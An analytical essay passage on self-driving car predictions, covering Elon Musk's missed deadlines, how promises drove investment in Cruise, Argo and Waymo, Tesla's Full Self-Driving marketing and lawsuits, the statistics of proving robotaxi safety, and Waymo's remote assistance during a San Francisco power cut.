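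SAE's standard contradicts him here, since it allows remote assistance at level 4 as long as nobody drives the car remotely. He has a better case with Zetsche, who spoke of vehicles that drive without human intervention. If those words are taken literally, Zetsche's forecast belongs with the failures. He also has a point about money, because a taxi that needs paid helpers saves less of the driver's wage than the forecasters assumed. How much less is hard to know, because the companies do not publish how often the cars need help. Brooks says people believe it is every few miles.

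His further claim that none of the forecasts has come true, even late, is hard to defend. Level 4 taxis were carrying paying passengers in several American cities when he wrote it, which is what Nair and Holman had described.

### Elon Musk's dates from 2014 to 2026

Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, has forecast self-driving cars more often than any other executive. The table lists some of his forecasts. Where he said "this year" or "next year", the deadline is the last day of that year, the latest date consistent with his words.

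| Date | Promise | Time allowed | Met by then? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2014 | A Tesla owner could sleep until the car arrives | 5 to 6 years, plus 2 to 3 for approval | No |
| Sept 2015 | A fully autonomous Tesla is ready | About 3 years, plus 1 to 3 for approval | No |
| Dec 2015 | Complete autonomy on any road, in any conditions | About 2 years | No |
| Oct 2016 | A drive from Los Angeles to New York without a touch | 14 months | No |
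| Spring 2017 | A driver can sleep at the wheel | About 2 years | No |
| Nov 2018 | Full self-driving as a general solution | 14 months | No |
| Apr 2019 | More than a million robotaxis | 20 months | No |
| July 2020 | Basic functions of level 5 complete | Under 6 months | No |
| Jan 2021 | Cars drive more reliably than a human | 11 months | No |
| May 2023 | Full autonomy | 7 months | No |
| Oct 2024 | Unsupervised driving in Texas and California | 15 months | No |
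| July 2025 | Robotaxis for about half the US population | 5 months | No |
| Jan 2026 | Fully autonomous cars in a quarter to half of the US | 11 months | Due at the end of December |
| Dec 2026 | Unsupervised driving works everywhere on Earth | 13 months | Due at the end of 2027 |

In October 2014, Musk forecast that self-driving cars were five or six years away, with extra years for approval. *Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years* (Korosec, 2015) reported that by December 2015 he had cut this to two years, moving the forecast date roughly two to three years earlier. This first major revision was in the wrong direction, and the 2014 forecast remains the least mistaken of those that have come due.

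Since then, the time between his forecasts and their target dates has varied from a few months to two years, without steadily shrinking. In December 2015 he expected complete autonomy in December 2017. Eleven years later, in December 2026, he expected it by the end of 2027, ten years after the earlier target.

The most specific forecast came in April 2019, when Musk said he was very confident of having more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year. Brooks and the investor Kai-Fu Lee agreed on Twitter that they would eat every Tesla robotaxi in service at the end of 2020. There were none. Tesla's first paid rides began in Austin in June 2025, with about ten cars and a safety monitor in the front seat of each.

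Musk has kept some promises about self-driving, but they were much smaller than the ones he missed. Hudson Labs (2026), which sells research tools to investors, scored his public predictions from 2019 onwards. Of the eleven he made about autonomy or robotaxis up to January 2021, ten failed. The other was met on 20 October 2020, when Tesla released a limited test version of its self-driving software, as he had announced eight days earlier. Hudson Labs counts anything late as a failure, but all ten would still have failed with an extra year. His predictions about factories did better in the same period because Tesla already knew how to build cars. He expected production of the Model Y by the summer of 2020, and it began that January.

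Musk has usually made an exception for regulators in his forecasts. That matters in some countries, but Hudson Labs points out that approval was not the only thing missing for his 2020 forecast, because the cars still needed supervision. Tesla's choices can also keep drivers in the cars. *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the company's taxis in the San Francisco Bay Area still have safety drivers because Tesla does not want to give the state the data it requires.

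The exception also makes his latest forecast hard to score. At the shareholders' meeting on 3 December 2026, he said he was 99 percent confident that the system would work "everywhere on Earth next year" (Ehsan, *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*, 2026). He added that its actual availability would depend on regulators (trend.at, *Tesla sollen laut Musk 2027 weltweit autonom fahren können*, 2026). If a country does not allow the cars to drive unsupervised, nobody can easily show that they would have failed there.

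Other Tesla executives now make narrower promises. In October 2026 the company's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said that customers' cars would drive without supervision in the second quarter of 2027. He described this as owners adding their cars to Tesla's robotaxi fleet, so Lambert concludes that the cars would drive themselves only where that fleet already operates. At the time the fleet covered parts of six metropolitan areas, mostly small ones, and largely stayed off motorways. Musk's January forecast of a quarter to half of the country by the end of the year is therefore likely to fail as well.

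Tesla has thus made the same move as Ford, about ten years later. Since 2016 it had sold customers software that was supposed to let a private car drive itself anywhere. The Cybercab, a two-seater, works only inside mapped areas, and an owner could not drive it out of them because it has no steering wheel or pedals. Hogan's *'End Of The Year': Tesla Says Cybercab Customer Deliveries Will Begin Soon* reports a Tesla vice-president's promise that the first deliveries to private buyers will come by the end of 2026, but Musk expects Tesla to keep the vast majority of the cars. He told shareholders in December that the company was being "a little bit slow" about selling them. Tesla's market value that week was $1.68 trillion, and Ehsan attributes much of it to the expectation that the cars will drive themselves.

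## How promises attracted money and money called for promises

In August 2016 Ford promised driverless taxis for 2021. Six months later it announced that it would put $1 billion into Argo AI, a startup only a few months old, to write the software for them. Ford had given the date before it chose the company that was supposed to meet it. Sociologists who study new technologies consider this order normal, though it would be odd if a forecast were only an estimate of how the engineering is going.

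### From promise to requirement

The sociology of expectations is the study of how forecasts affect a technology's development, whether or not they are accurate. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) is a journal editorial that introduces the subject. In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) argue that expectations matter most before a product reaches the market, because nobody has yet shown that it is useful and somebody has to keep paying for it. Driverless cars were in that position for most of the 2010s.

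The central claim of Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, is that people convert promises into requirements. Sociologists call the process the promise-requirement cycle and generally credit the idea to him. A vague promise leads to funded work, which its sponsors shelter for a time from ordinary commercial pressure, and that work gives rise to new promises. For driverless cars, the cycle looks roughly like this:

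1. A company announces a product and a year.
2. The announcement attracts investors, partners and engineers.
3. The new backers want a plan, so the promise becomes a list of deadlines that are costly to miss.
4. Competitors' boards and shareholders ask what they are doing about it, and the competitors announce dates too.
5. The first company cites those announcements as evidence that the technology is coming, and raises more money.

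The third step was unusually explicit at Cruise, the startup that General Motors bought in 2016. In November 2017, GM promised a robotaxi service for 2019. In May 2018, SoftBank's Vision Fund agreed to invest $2.25 billion in Cruise, with $900 million up front and the other $1.35 billion when the cars were ready for commercial service.

The cycle explains why money arrives, but not whether the promised product will follow. It can end well, as it did for chip makers. For decades they planned around Moore's law, the forecast that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling, partly because each expected its competitors to keep up, and their spending helped make the forecast come true. The result was more mixed in van Lente's own example, the international race for high-definition television. Japanese and European programmes spent heavily on analogue systems, but the sets became common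 only in the 2000s, in digital form.

### General Motors, Ford and Uber

GM announced the purchase of Cruise in March 2016. Fortune (2016) reported a price "north of $1 billion" and said the companies had first discussed a smaller investment and agreed on a takeover in less than six weeks. Cruise had raised just over $18 million from venture capitalists, who had last valued it at about $90 million.

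In July, GM's finance chief said the company had paid only $581 million in cash and stock. In *More on What GM Paid To Buy Cruise Automation*, Primack (2016) attributes the gap to a narrow definition of the deal's value. Startup takeovers often include money that staff receive only if they stay, and a buyer can count that as pay rather than as part of the price. Even $581 million was more than six times Cruise's previous valuation. In October 2018, Honda bought a $750 million stake that valued Cruise at $14.6 billion (Honda, 2018), over three years before Cruise carried its first paying passenger without a driver.

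Ford was also paying for a team of engineers. Ford (2017) announced that Argo, whose founders had led work at Google and Uber, would build the software for its "fully autonomous vehicle coming in 2021". Ford would spread the $1 billion over five years, or about $200 million a year. IBTimes UK's *Ford is investing $1 billion in self-driving tech startup Argo AI* reported that Mark Fields, Ford's chief executive, said a separate company could recruit with competitive pay and shares of its own. The Christian Science Monitor's *Ford bets $1B on Argo AI* suggested that Ford "may have just pulled into the lead" in the race for self-driving cars, although Ford had only committed money that day.

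Uber had started earlier, hiring about 40 people from a robotics centre at Carnegie Mellon University in 2015. In August 2016 it bought Otto, a self-driving truck startup less than a year old, for shares reportedly worth up to $680 million, depending on whether the team met its targets. Travis Kalanick, Uber's chief executive, called the technology existential for the company, since a competitor without drivers to pay could undercut its fares.

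Waymo sued Uber in February 2017, alleging that Anthony Levandowski, a founder of Otto, had downloaded about 14,000 confidential files before he left Google. Google had paid him about $120 million in bonuses. Uber denied using Waymo's secrets but settled for about $245 million in shares in February 2018, a few days into the trial. Levandowski later pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret and received a presidential pardon. Because so few engineers had the necessary experience, both companies were willing to spend as much paying or fighting over one of them as companies normally spend on whole firms.

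These events fit the cycle of promises and investment, but GM, Ford and Uber may simply have reacted to the same progress in machine vision. Ford made its promise before it invested in a software company, which favours the cycle, as does the bank analyst Max Warburton's account of carmakers worn down by being called dinosaurs. Both explanations are probably partly right, and nobody has measured how much each contributed.

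### How much the industry spent

The Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, counted about $80 billion of investment in self-driving technology between August 2014 and June 2017. In early 2020 The Information, a technology news site, estimated that about 30 companies had spent a total of $16 billion on the technology, with Waymo, Cruise and Uber accounting for half. By 2022 Bloomberg was citing a figure of about $100 billion from the consultancy McKinsey.

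The Information's total of $16 billion is far lower than Brookings's $80 billion, even though it covers a later date, because The Information counted spending on development and Brookings counted deals. In March 2017, for example, Intel agreed to pay $15.3 billion for Mobileye, which already had a profitable business in driver assistance. Nearly all of that money went to Mobileye's shareholders rather than to new engineering. The $16 billion is therefore the better measure of how hard companies tried to build driverless cars before 2020, while the $80 billion is more useful for judging how much money changed hands because people expected those cars.

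### Waymo's value from 2018 to 2026

| Date | Value | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Aug 2018 | $175 billion | Estimate by analysts at Morgan Stanley, a bank |
| Sept 2019 | $105 billion | The same bank's revised estimate |
| Mar 2020 | About $30 billion | Reported price in the first sale of shares outside Alphabet, Waymo's parent |
| Oct 2024 | Over $45 billion | Reported price in a $5.6 billion funding round |
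| Feb 2026 | $126 billion | Price in a $16 billion funding round |

The figures resemble Gartner's curve, with a peak, a trough and a recovery, but the first two were analyst estimates that nobody paid. Part of the fall between 2019 and 2020 may reflect the difference between an analyst's opinion and an investor's offer. Stock markets were also collapsing in March 2020 because of the pandemic.

More than half of Morgan Stanley's 2018 estimate of Waymo's value came from freight and deliveries, and Waymo shelved its trucking work in 2023. Morgan Stanley cut the estimate in 2019 because robotaxis were arriving more slowly than it had expected and still needed safety drivers. Waymo's value then reached its lowest point in 2020, the year it opened driverless rides to the public.

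By February 2026 Waymo was providing more than 400,000 rides a week, according to *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). Investors were still paying mainly for growth. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo and several smaller businesses had revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1.5 billion a year at that rate. Waymo's $126 billion valuation is about 85 times that annual figure, and the division still loses money.

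When Waymo raised the February funding, it also made a new promise to expand into more than 20 additional cities during 2026. At the end of October it was operating in 15 American cities, up from six metropolitan areas in February, so it will probably miss that target if the promise was to carry passengers in all of them. In October it also borrowed $5 billion, its first debt. Lenders earn only interest, however large the market becomes, so they care more than shareholders do about whether a company can pay its bills. Their willingness to lend suggests they considered Waymo a fairly safe borrower, though they may have been counting on Alphabet's wealth.

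### Tesla's customers pay in advance

Tesla raised money for its promise from car buyers as well as investors. On 19 October 2016 Musk told reporters that every car leaving the factory had the hardware for level 5. Buyers could now order "Full Self-Driving Capability". Korosec (2016), in *4 Reasons Why Tesla’s Autonomous Driving Announcement Matters*, gave the price as $8,000 and noted that it was unclear when customers could use it. Court records show that Thomas LoSavio, a Californian who bought a Model S in early 2017, paid that sum as $5,000 for Enhanced Autopilot, a set of driver assistance features, and $3,000 for full self-driving.

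InsideEVs' *Let's Dive Into Recent Changes To Tesla Autopilot Feature Availability* describes customers who paid the $3,000 as buying access to software that did not exist yet. The Drive explains that they got a lower price than they would pay later, if and when Tesla released the software. Musk's dates therefore helped to sell the option, because paying early made more sense the sooner a buyer expected to use it. Tesla took the option off its order page in October 2018, when Musk said it was causing too much confusion. Tesla brought it back in early 2019 with some working driver assistance features included, and by September 2022 the price had reached $15,000.

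The small print made the product seem nearer than it was, because it set a rule for using something that nobody had built. Tesla told buyers on its website that they could earn money with a self-driving Tesla only on the company's own ride network, and promised to give details the following year.

Mike Ramsey, an analyst at Gartner, told Korosec the day after the announcement, "We now have a price for full autonomy." Full autonomy was still only a promise. Ramsey also expected the price to put "a huge amount of pressure on the other automakers", as in the fourth step of the cycle.

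Musk's claim about the hardware also proved wrong, apart from his missed dates. In 2024 he told investors that Tesla would have to replace the third-generation computers of customers who had bought the self-driving option. Those computers were already newer than the ones in the 2016 cars. He added that he was "kind of glad" so few people had bought the option.

### The 2016 video

With the announcement, Tesla released a video of a Model X driving through streets and along a motorway to the company's headquarters, where it parks. According to a caption, the car is driving itself and "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons". Musk tweeted that the car drove with no human input at all.

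In July 2022, Ashok Elluswamy, now Tesla's head of AI, testified about how his team made the company's promotional self-driving video. He was questioned by lawyers for the family of Walter Huang, an Apple engineer who died in a 2018 crash while using Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system. Claims Journal's *Tesla Video Promoting Self-Driving Was Staged, Engineer Testifies* (2023) reports that the team mapped the route in 3D beforehand, drivers had to take over during test runs, and one car hit a fence in Tesla's car park while trying to park itself. The software in customers' cars could not stop at a red light or set off at a green one.

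Elluswamy said that Musk had asked for the demonstration and that its purpose was "to portray what was possible to build into the system". A prototype on a rehearsed route can honestly show what is possible, but the caption did not mention the map or the failed attempts, and viewers could order the feature the same day. The video was still on Tesla's website in August 2025.

### What regulators and courts have decided

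The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ruled in December 2025 that Tesla had broken state law by marketing driver assistance as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". It adopted the findings of an administrative judge, who wrote that the naming followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers" (quoted in Electrek, 2026). The judge had proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's state licences to make and sell cars, but the DMV instead gave the company 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025).

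Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing, having already renamed its other product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It thereby avoided a suspension, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). Tesla has also sued to overturn the false advertising ruling. It argues that the DMV produced no evidence of a confused customer and that nobody can buy or use the system without seeing warnings to supervise it, according to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*.

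LoSavio sued Tesla for refunds in 2022, and in August 2025 Judge Rita Lin allowed thousands of Californian buyers to join him in a class action over the hardware claim. *Redacted Order Certifying Classes and Appointing Counsel* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) sets out evidence that Tesla had never applied to the state for approval of a level 3 or higher car. Tesla's marketing had suggested that full self-driving was waiting for validation and regulatory approval, so this evidence weakens Musk's usual caveat about regulators.

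In October 2026 an appeals court reversed Lin's order. Ehsan (2026) explains in *Tesla Just Won in Court* that the hardware claim was on the Autopilot page of Tesla's website, which buyers could skip when making a purchase. The plaintiffs therefore could not show that everyone in the class had seen the claim. Lin had reasoned that Tesla sells directly and runs no conventional advertising, so almost anyone spending thousands of dollars on the package would have read that page. The judges did not decide whether the claim was false, and the case continues, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). But few people will sue individually over a few thousand dollars. Another owner has proposed a nationwide class for cars with the older hardware in *Class Action Complaint* (2026).

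Later that month a court in Seoul rejected refund claims from 88 Tesla owners. It found that the package had never promised cars that drive without human involvement, and that Tesla had already delivered some of the features (Colliander, 2026, *Domstol*). The Californian regulator and the Korean court thus interpreted nearly the same product name in opposite ways. SAE discourages the term "self-driving" because of this ambiguity.

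Investors who sued Tesla have had no more success than customers. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla, Elon Musk End Investor Autopilot Accusations on Appeal* (2025) reports that an appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit by two Michigan pension funds in December 2025. The court read Musk's safety claims to mean that a driver is safer with the technology than without it. Tesla's largest defeat was a $243 million jury verdict over a fatal crash, which it has appealed. That case concerned Autopilot, not the sale of Full Self-Driving.

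### Whether investors believed the dates

Investors may have committed these sums without expecting driverless cars by 2020 or 2021. An investor can sensibly pay for a small chance of a very large market, just as an oil company drills wells that it expects to be dry.

Suppose that success with robotaxis would be worth $100 billion to GM, and that GM wants a return of 10 percent a year on risky investments. If success would take t years, a $1 billion purchase breaks even when

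chance of success = 1 ÷ (100 ÷ 1.1ᵗ)

The chance of success has to be 1.6 percent if success is five years away and 2.6 percent if it is ten years away. GM could therefore have paid the same price for Cruise whether it privately thought robotaxis might arrive in 2021 or in 2026, even while believing that they would most likely never come. This calculation leaves out the billions that Cruise needed afterwards, but GM could decide each year whether to spend more.

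Carmakers and Uber also had existing businesses to protect. Kalanick had reason to invest if he thought Uber might not survive a competitor having driverless cars first, even if he did not think they were close. An investor can also profit without any product by selling to a more hopeful investor. SoftBank put $900 million into Cruise in 2018 and sold its stake to GM for $2.1 billion in 2022, less than three years before GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis.

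Dates did matter to some valuations, though. At the same 10 percent a year, a two-year delay lowers the present value of a business by only about 17 percent. Morgan Stanley cut its estimate for Waymo by 40 percent in thirteen months. A delay alone would have to be more than five years to explain that cut. Its analysts must have either pushed the date back a long way or become much less hopeful about the business itself, so they had probably taken the original schedule fairly seriously.

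The argument about small chances also defends the investors better than it defends the executives. Fields told the public that Ford would have a driverless taxi in 2021, not that it had a modest chance of one. The argument doesn't apply to most of Tesla's customers either. A venture capitalist can back twenty startups and do well if one succeeds, but a buyer who paid $3,000 in 2016 made one bet and could gain, at most, the software for one car.

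## Why a good demonstration was far from a driverless service

Buyers of Tesla's self-driving option had seen a video of a car driving itself. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, had stronger evidence because he had ridden around Palo Alto in one of Google's cars in about 2014. In Patel's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, a podcast interview from October 2025, he recalls that the car drove perfectly and that he thought the technology was very close. Waymo opened its driverless rides to the public about six years after that ride.

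A car that completes one trip perfectly may still have an error rate thousands of times too high for it to run without a driver. In the 2010s nobody knew how quickly that rate would fall, and test drives were a poor way to find out.

### What a flawless ride proves

Suppose that a car makes a serious mistake once in every M miles on average, and that the mistakes come at random. The chance of a trip of d miles without one is

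e^(−d/M)

A car that fails once in 1,000 miles has a 97 percent chance of a perfect 30-mile demonstration. Even a car that fails once in 100 miles has a 74 percent chance. A passenger on a perfect ride therefore learns little more than that the car is probably not terrible.

Those failures happen constantly across a fleet. Waymo's cars drove more than four million miles a week in February 2026, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). At one failure per 1,000 miles, they would fail more than 4,000 times a week.

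Owning a car for a year is not a much better test. An American who drives 13,000 miles a year in a car that fails once in 10,000 miles will see roughly one failure a year, and could reasonably think the system is finished. *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Waymo calls the plan to develop driver assistance into full self-driving a "false summit", a place that looks like the top of the mountain until the climber gets there. Waymo has an interest in saying this because it competes with Tesla, but the arithmetic above supports the warning.

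### The long tail

In the 2015 talk in which he hoped his son would never need a licence, Chris Urmson showed one of Google's cars encountering a woman in an electric wheelchair who was chasing a duck in circles. Other examples include a fire hose lying across the street, a mattress sliding off a lorry, and a police officer's hand signals contradicting a green light. Each is so rare that most drivers never see it, but events like these happen all the time.

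Some unfamiliar situations need no special preparation. Google's car slowed down for the wheelchair and the duck, which is a sensible response to almost anything unfamiliar. But slowing down is not always enough. A car that stops in front of a fire engine blocks it, and one that stops on a motorway may be hit from behind.

A made-up example shows why more driving helps less than one might expect. Suppose that 10,000 kinds of unusual situation matter for safety, and that each occurs on average once in 10 million miles. A car then meets one of them every 1,000 miles on average. Google's cars drove themselves for about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015, as Kalra and Paddock report in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Over that distance, a fleet would meet only about 12 percent of the kinds. Even if engineers fixed every problem they saw, a car would still meet a new kind about every 1,140 miles,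 barely better than the original 1,000. After 10 million miles, the fleet would still not have met about 37 percent of the kinds.

More examples of ordinary driving do little to prepare a network for rare events. Training adjusts a network's weights in proportion to its errors, so another picture of an empty suburban road that the network already interprets correctly changes almost nothing. Companies therefore search their recordings for rare events, stage them on test tracks and simulate them, but engineers can only stage or simulate events they have thought of. Drago Anguelov, who led Waymo's research, said in a 2021 talk that getting machine learning to deal reliably with cases that have almost no examples was still an open research problem.

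The benchmark failures of the same years had the same cause. Networks did worst on cases unlike their training data, and a driverless car encounters such cases while moving at speed.

A large fleet finds rare events faster. An American who drives for sixty years covers about 800,000 miles, and Waymo's fleet drives about five times that every week. Vincent Vanhoucke, a Waymo engineer, said in early 2025 that the fleet encountered every week or month what a person might experience once in a lifetime.

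### How many miles it takes to prove a car safe

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how far a company would have to test its cars to prove them safe. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. They first asked how many miles driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that their death rate was no higher.

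If a car causes r deaths per mile, the chance that it drives n miles without one is about e^(−rn), the same formula as for the demonstration. To be 95 percent confident, a company needs a distance that a car no safer than human drivers would complete without a death only 5 percent of the time:

e^(−rn) = 0.05

n = −ln(0.05) ÷ r = 3.00 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would cover 21.9 million miles a year, so they would need about 12.5 years to drive about 275 million miles. Google had 55 cars at the time.

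This is the easiest version of the test, because it assumes that nobody dies. Even a car with half the human death rate would probably fail it, since it would have only a 22 percent chance of driving 275 million miles without a death.

Proving that a car is better than human drivers takes much longer. Kalra and Paddock consider a car that is 20 percent safer, with 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles. After 5 billion miles, human drivers would have caused about 54 deaths and the cars about 43, a difference just large enough to stand out from chance. But a trial of that length would have only a 50 percent chance of detecting the improvement. Raising that chance to 80 percent takes more than 11 billion miles, or just over 500 years for the hundred cars.

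Injuries are more common than deaths, so their rate is easier to measure. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would show that a car's injury rate was no higher than theirs. The hundred cars could drive that far in about two months. A company could therefore learn something about its injury rate before launch, but it had to guess its death rate.

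The 275 million miles are also only what a company would need to prove its cars safe, so a car might have been safe enough in 2018 without anyone being able to show it. Waymo started running cars without drivers before it had such proof. In a February 2026 letter, published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, it reported results from its first 127 million driverless miles.

Kalra (2016) pointed out in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that 10,000 cars could cover the distance in six weeks, and concluded that widespread deployment would be "the true test". A regulator who demanded the proof before allowing deployment would therefore probably never get it. She and Paddock recommended simulations, staged tests and small pilot services, with rules that change as the results come in. The companies later did roughly that, but Ford's chief executive could not have learned from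 any of it in 2016 whether his taxi would be safe enough by 2021.

### Ten doublings

A company can measure failures that happen more often than deaths and try to extrapolate from them. Suppose that a car makes one serious mistake per 1,000 miles and its makers want one per million miles. (By Kalra and Paddock's figures, human drivers had a reported crash about every 526,000 miles.) The car has to become 1,000 times more reliable, which means doubling its reliability about ten times (2¹⁰ is 1,024).

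| If reliability doubles every | Ten doublings take | Starting in 2015, the car is ready in |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5 years | 2020 |
| 1 year | 10 years | 2025 |
| 2 years | 20 years | 2035 |

Two engineers who agreed on how well the car drove in 2015 could still disagree by fifteen years about when it would be ready. Misjudging its starting performance by a factor of two would move the date by only one doubling, but misjudging the time performance took to double by the same factor would move it by five or ten years.

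### California's disengagement reports

The best public record of progress came from California, which required companies to report every disengagement in tests with a driver at the wheel. A disengagement counted if the technology failed or if safety required the driver to take over at once. Google, and later Waymo, reported these averages:

| Year to November | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|
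| 2015 | 1,200 |
| 2016 | 5,100 |
| 2017 | 5,600 |
| 2018 | 11,200 |
| 2019 | 13,200 |
| 2020 | 29,900 |
| 2021 | 8,000 |
| 2022 | 17,100 |

From 2015 to 2016, reliability doubled about every six months. At that rate, the cars would have reached a million miles per disengagement in 2020, the year that many companies were promising. The match may be a coincidence, since several of them had named the date before the 2016 figures came out. But from 2016 to 2017 the average rose by only 9 percent, a rate of one doubling in about eight years. At that pace, the cars would not have reached a million miles per disengagement until the 2070s.

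The average distance Waymo's test cars drove between disengagements doubled about every 13 months over the five years to 2020, then fell by almost three-quarters in 2021. Waymo had greatly expanded its testing in San Francisco, where the streets are much harder to drive than in the suburbs, so the fall did not mean that its cars had become that much worse.

These figures are poor evidence for several reasons besides the choice of roads. Companies decided for themselves which takeovers had been necessary for safety. For 2018, Apple reported about one disengagement per mile and Waymo one per 11,200 miles, mainly because Apple had counted nearly every takeover for much of the year. Tesla classed its system as driver assistance, so it reported almost no test miles. Baidu reported a lower rate than Waymo in 2019, but that rate was based on only six disengagements in about 108,000 miles, and by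 chance there could easily have been three or ten.

A disengagement also does not mean that the car would have crashed. Google simulated what would have happened after 69 of the takeovers in its first report, and found that the car would have touched something in 13 of them. Cautious test drivers make testing safer but take over more often, so a company that wanted good figures had a reason to tell its drivers to wait before intervening.

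Disengagement rates also did not predict safety well. Cruise reported one disengagement in about 96,000 miles for 2022, less than a fifth of Waymo's rate. The following year, an accident led Cruise to suspend its service.

### The march of nines

Karpathy attributes the delay to what he calls the "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90 percent of the time has the first nine. The second nine is 99 percent, and the third is 99.9 percent. "Every single nine is the same amount of work", he told Patel, so going from 99.9 to 99.99 percent takes as long as going from zero to 90, although a passenger would hardly notice the difference.

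Each nine divides the failure rate by ten, which takes about 3.3 doublings of the distance between failures. Going from one failure per thousand miles to one per million takes three nines. Karpathy estimates that Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there. Two nines would mean a doubling every nine months, and three would mean one every six. Even the person in charge could not say afterwards which rate was right, and over ten doublings the two differ by two and a half years.

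His rule comes from experience and may not always hold. Each nine may be harder than the last because failures get harder to find. A car that fails once in 1,000 miles must drive 100,000 miles to produce a hundred failures, while a car that fails once in a million miles must drive 100 million. The work for each nine stays constant only if the fleet or the simulations grow tenfold each time.

Better methods could also make the later nines easier to reach. Patel suggested that much of the decade had been spent on basic perception and a little common sense, which general AI models now provide with little extra work. A car with such a model might correctly interpret a person waving traffic down a side road without having trained on that scene. Karpathy was not fully convinced, and replied that these models still make many mistakes. He also thinks that self-driving is unfinished and that "the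 end is not near", because he would call it finished when self-driving cars are so common that people no longer need a licence. By that standard he is right, but passengers in several cities were already riding without a driver when he said it.

### How companies launched without all the nines

Waymo could remove the driver before its cars were reliable everywhere because it limited where they drove and kept people available for the cases the cars could not handle.

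Limiting the area where a car drives makes it more reliable without any improvement in the software. Suppose a car fails once in 10,000 miles across a whole city, and nine-tenths of the failures happen on the worst tenth of the roads. If the company avoids those roads, the car fails once in 90,000 miles, a gain of more than three doublings. Keeping the car off the streets in snow helps in the same way. Detailed maps also help because they give the car the positions of lanes and traffic lights in advance, so its cameras only have to detect whether a light is red and whether anything has changed.

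Each new city brings back some of the rare situations that are hard for driverless cars to handle. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that as Waymo expanded to 15 American cities, its cars kept meeting situations they were not prepared for. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, describes a CNN investigation that found disrupted emergency responses and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists, though it acknowledged that the cars may reduce many of the risks of human driving.

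Companies use remote assistance for the remaining cases. Waymo's cars send requests for help to a pool of staff, who answer within seconds. The software keeps driving while it waits and can reject the advice. In one of Waymo's examples, a car delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

Advising a car remotely is safer than steering it remotely, because a delay matters less. Waymo's signals take about 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and its American centres, and about 250 milliseconds between a car and its centres in the Philippines, where about half of the assistants work. At 25 miles per hour, a car travels nine feet in 250 milliseconds. Tesla lets its remote staff drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but had not used it outside training by February 2026.

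In 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, asked seven companies how often their cars need remote help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, his office's report, says all seven refused to answer. Waymo replied that its cars resolve most requests themselves before anyone answers and that requests per mile had fallen, but it gave no figures. Motional, another robotaxi developer, said that unusual stationary obstacles caused about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and only about 6 percent now. That suggests its engineers have dealt with one part of the tail of rare situations, though the smaller share does not show whether the total number of interactions has fallen.

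Waymo said it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time. Its service had 3,000 cars and gave 400,000 rides a week, so the assistants worked roughly 70 × 168 = 11,760 hours a week, or less than two minutes per ride. A taxi driver is needed for the whole ride, so remote assistance costs only a small part of the wage that a robotaxi saves.

The same numbers do not show that help is rare. If each answer takes 15 seconds and the assistants are busy half the time, they answer one request for every three miles the fleet drives. That would match the rumour of help "every few miles" that Brooks mentioned.

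### The San Francisco power cut

A small staff can serve a large fleet only because the cars usually need help at different times. On 20 December 2025, many of them needed it at once. A power cut affected up to 130,000 customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), and traffic lights went dark across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

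Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars began asking for human confirmation at dark traffic lights when the fleet was small, and that these requests had caused no trouble in smaller power cuts. In this larger one, the requests piled up, and the waiting cars added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended the service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

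Brooks concludes that Waymo clearly did not have enough people on duty. That is true of the worst moments, but the total work was probably modest. If each of the day's 7,000 crossings at dark signals had taken an assistant 30 seconds, the work would have come to about 58 hours, or a normal shift for seven or eight people. Delays build up when many requests arrive together. If 1,000 cars (Brooks's guess for the number on the road) send requests within the same minute and 70 people take 30 seconds over each answer, the last car waits about seven minutes, long enough to block a junction. The staff also had to cover other cities.

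The cars blocked one another, which made the jam harder to clear. A post by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that someone may have to move particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff deal with each car separately. The power cut also disrupted mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and the cars need those networks to reach the staff.

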